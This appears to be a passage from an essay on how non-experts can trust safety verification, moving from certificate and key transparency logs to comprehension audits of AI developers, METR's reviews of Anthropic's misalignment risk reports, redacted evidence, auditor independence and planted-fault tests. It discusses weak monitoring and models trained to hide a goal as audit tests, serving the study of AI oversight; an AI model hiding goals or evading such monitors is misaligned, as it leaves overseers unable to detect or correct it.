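Internet security has a more successful version of the same idea. The certificate authorities that browsers rely on can vouch for a wrong key. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google and many other sites. An attacker used one to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. Most browsers showed no warning, because DigiNotar's signature was genuine. Chrome did show a warning, because it had a built-in list of the authorities that Google used. An Iranian user asked about the warning on a Google help forum.

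One report was enough that time because the user posted a copy of the certificate, and anyone with the right software could confirm that DigiNotar had signed it and that Google had never asked for it. A voter whose ballot was altered has no comparable evidence.

Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that are supposed to contain every certificate. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates unless they come with signed promises from log operators to include them. An operator can add entries to a log but can't secretly change or remove them. The operator regularly publishes a signed fingerprint of the log's whole contents, and altering any entry would change the fingerprint. Software can confirm that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries using a proof of only about 30 short numbers.

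Ordinary users do nothing. Website owners, or companies they hire, watch the logs for certificates that the owners didn't request. Finding a false certificate after it is issued is enough, because the watchers can ask browser makers to stop accepting it, and an authority that issues false certificates risks losing its business.

The method fails when nobody is watching the public logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them until September 2025. Cloudflare sells alerts about new certificates, but it said its own alerts had not covered this kind of certificate and that it received too many notices to look at them all.

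Messaging apps have begun to use similar logs for their users' keys, which automates most of the fingerprint comparison that so few of Signal's users managed. WhatsApp introduced such a log in 2023. Suppose Mallory controls the server and wants to give Alice a false key for Bob. If he leaves the false key out of the log, Alice's app rejects it. If he puts it in, Bob's app finds a key under Bob's name that it didn't make, and warns him. Mallory could try to show Alice and Bob different versions of the log, so independent auditors publish or compare fingerprints of the log. Alice and Bob don't have to compare 60 digits with each other, but Bob still has to understand the warning and take it seriously.

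### Auditing what developers understand

Google either requested a certificate or didn't, but most claims about the safety of an AI system are less clear-cut, and the few people who can judge them often work for the developer. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield worry that even these people will soon be unable to judge them, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. They propose having independent experts test whether the developers understand their own work.

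The auditors first spend time inside the company, learning its systems and following its projects. They then choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team. The team learns of the audit shortly before a meeting of up to 90 minutes, so it has little time to cram. At the meeting, the people responsible explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it fails. They can use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to produce answers.

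Each important aspect needs only one person in the room who understands it. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the field as a whole can't. The team passes, passes on condition that it fixes certain gaps, or fails. A team with a single critical gap fails, and the company must then pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures could force the company to withdraw systems it has already released.

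The number of audits needed follows from the same formula as the altered ballots, with r as the share of work that would fail.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These figures assume that the auditors choose at random and always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognised it only half the time, the chance of 22 audits finding a failure when 10% of the work deserves to fail would drop from 90% to 68%. A run of passes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even perfect auditors would pass 22 pieces of work in a row about 5% of the time if one piece in eight deserved to fail.

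For a first trial, the paper suggests 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. That is little work for a large AI company, but nobody has run such a trial. One aim would be for two auditors to agree at least 90% of the time when grading separately. Agreement would show that the grading is consistent, but both auditors could still miss the same problems.

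The paper's evidence that audits are needed comes from public AI projects on GitHub. On changes that showed signs of AI use, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line of code by June 2026 as in early 2024. On other changes, they were writing 46% as many. Regular contributors were also submitting more code, with a median increase of 183%, so reviewers could be working as hard as before while giving each line far less attention. The study did not measure understanding, and developers at AI companies may work differently.

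Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means something only if the approver understands the system, which is too strong as a general rule. A mathematician can reasonably accept a theorem that Lean has checked without following the proof, and the tenant in a debate about a lease can find the answer without reading all 80 pages. The argument is more convincing for the work they have in mind. No program can confirm that a change to a model's training was wise, so if the people responsible don't understand it, there may be no other check.

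### Evidence the public cannot see

Comprehension audits are a proposal, but outside experts already review some of the companies' safety claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done this several times for Anthropic. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models act against their developers' intentions, had been low in July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

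Some of the reviewers' reasons came from an internal version of the report that Anthropic had given METR. Examples in it made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider who read the public report carefully would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. This is a good argument for giving reviewers private access, but nobody outside could check their reading of those examples. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

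In November, METR followed with a more thorough assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. By then, Anthropic had begun giving METR's staff access similar to an employee's. This time, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published its overall conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions matter more because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts might have interpreted it differently.

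The chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Like most non-expert overseers, the members of Parliament know what the auditor concluded and roughly what kind of evidence it saw, and they have to decide how much to trust it.

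### Telling a good auditor from a bad one

A correct verdict is weak evidence that an auditor is competent. If a model is safe, a careful auditor and a careless one will both report that it is. A bad auditor could build a perfect record this way over several years and fail only on the first dangerous model.

Criticism is better evidence, because a company's favoured auditor has less reason to publish it. METR has published it repeatedly. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the February 2026 report, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the August one, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings make it hard to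 argue that METR simply approves whatever a company writes, but they don't show that it would notice everything that matters or be equally blunt if a billion-dollar release depended on the answer.

Non-experts can also look at who has power over the auditor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point seems the strongest. METR's published criticism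 is some evidence that friendships haven't silenced it, but honesty wouldn't give it the power to stop a release. Bodkin and colleagues suggest mandatory audits in which the company can't choose its auditor, which would address the problem of authority better than finding auditors with fewer ties to the industry.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, calls for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they could judge the reasoning, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Most non-experts couldn't follow the evidence, but they could see whether rival companies and independent scientists had examined it and what they objected to, much as people who stay at home rely on election observers. Non-experts could do this only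 if the evidence were published, and White's letter shows how much a company may withhold.

An AI model might be able to judge the auditors' reasoning for people who can't. Anthropic already does something like this in its *Risk Report* (2026), which includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. But non-experts would then have to decide whether to trust the model's judgement. Researchers could test a model on pairs of safety arguments that experts have already judged, asking it to choose the better argument in each pair. The test would need many pairs, because a model that only guessed would agree with the experts on at least 55 of 100 pairs about 18% of the time.

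Such a test would grade models against expert opinion, which can be wrong. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them, and a non-expert could not tell it from a model with poor judgement.

Non-experts would learn more from a test with planted faults, like the canaries that Mitchell and colleagues propose for reviewers. Suppose an independent group hides five known faults in the material that an auditor reviews. If a careful auditor finds each fault with probability 80% and a careless one with probability 20%, the careful auditor has a 94% chance of finding at least three, and the careless one has a 6% chance. A member of Parliament could interpret that score without understanding any of the faults. Researchers could do something similar for misalignment by training a model to hide a goal and seeing whether auditors discover it.

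An expert still has to write the faults, and the score is informative only if they resemble real ones. Auditors who find the errors that people think to plant may still miss the ones an AI system makes. Auditors may also look harder than usual if they know they are being tested, so the best time to plant a fault is during an ordinary audit.
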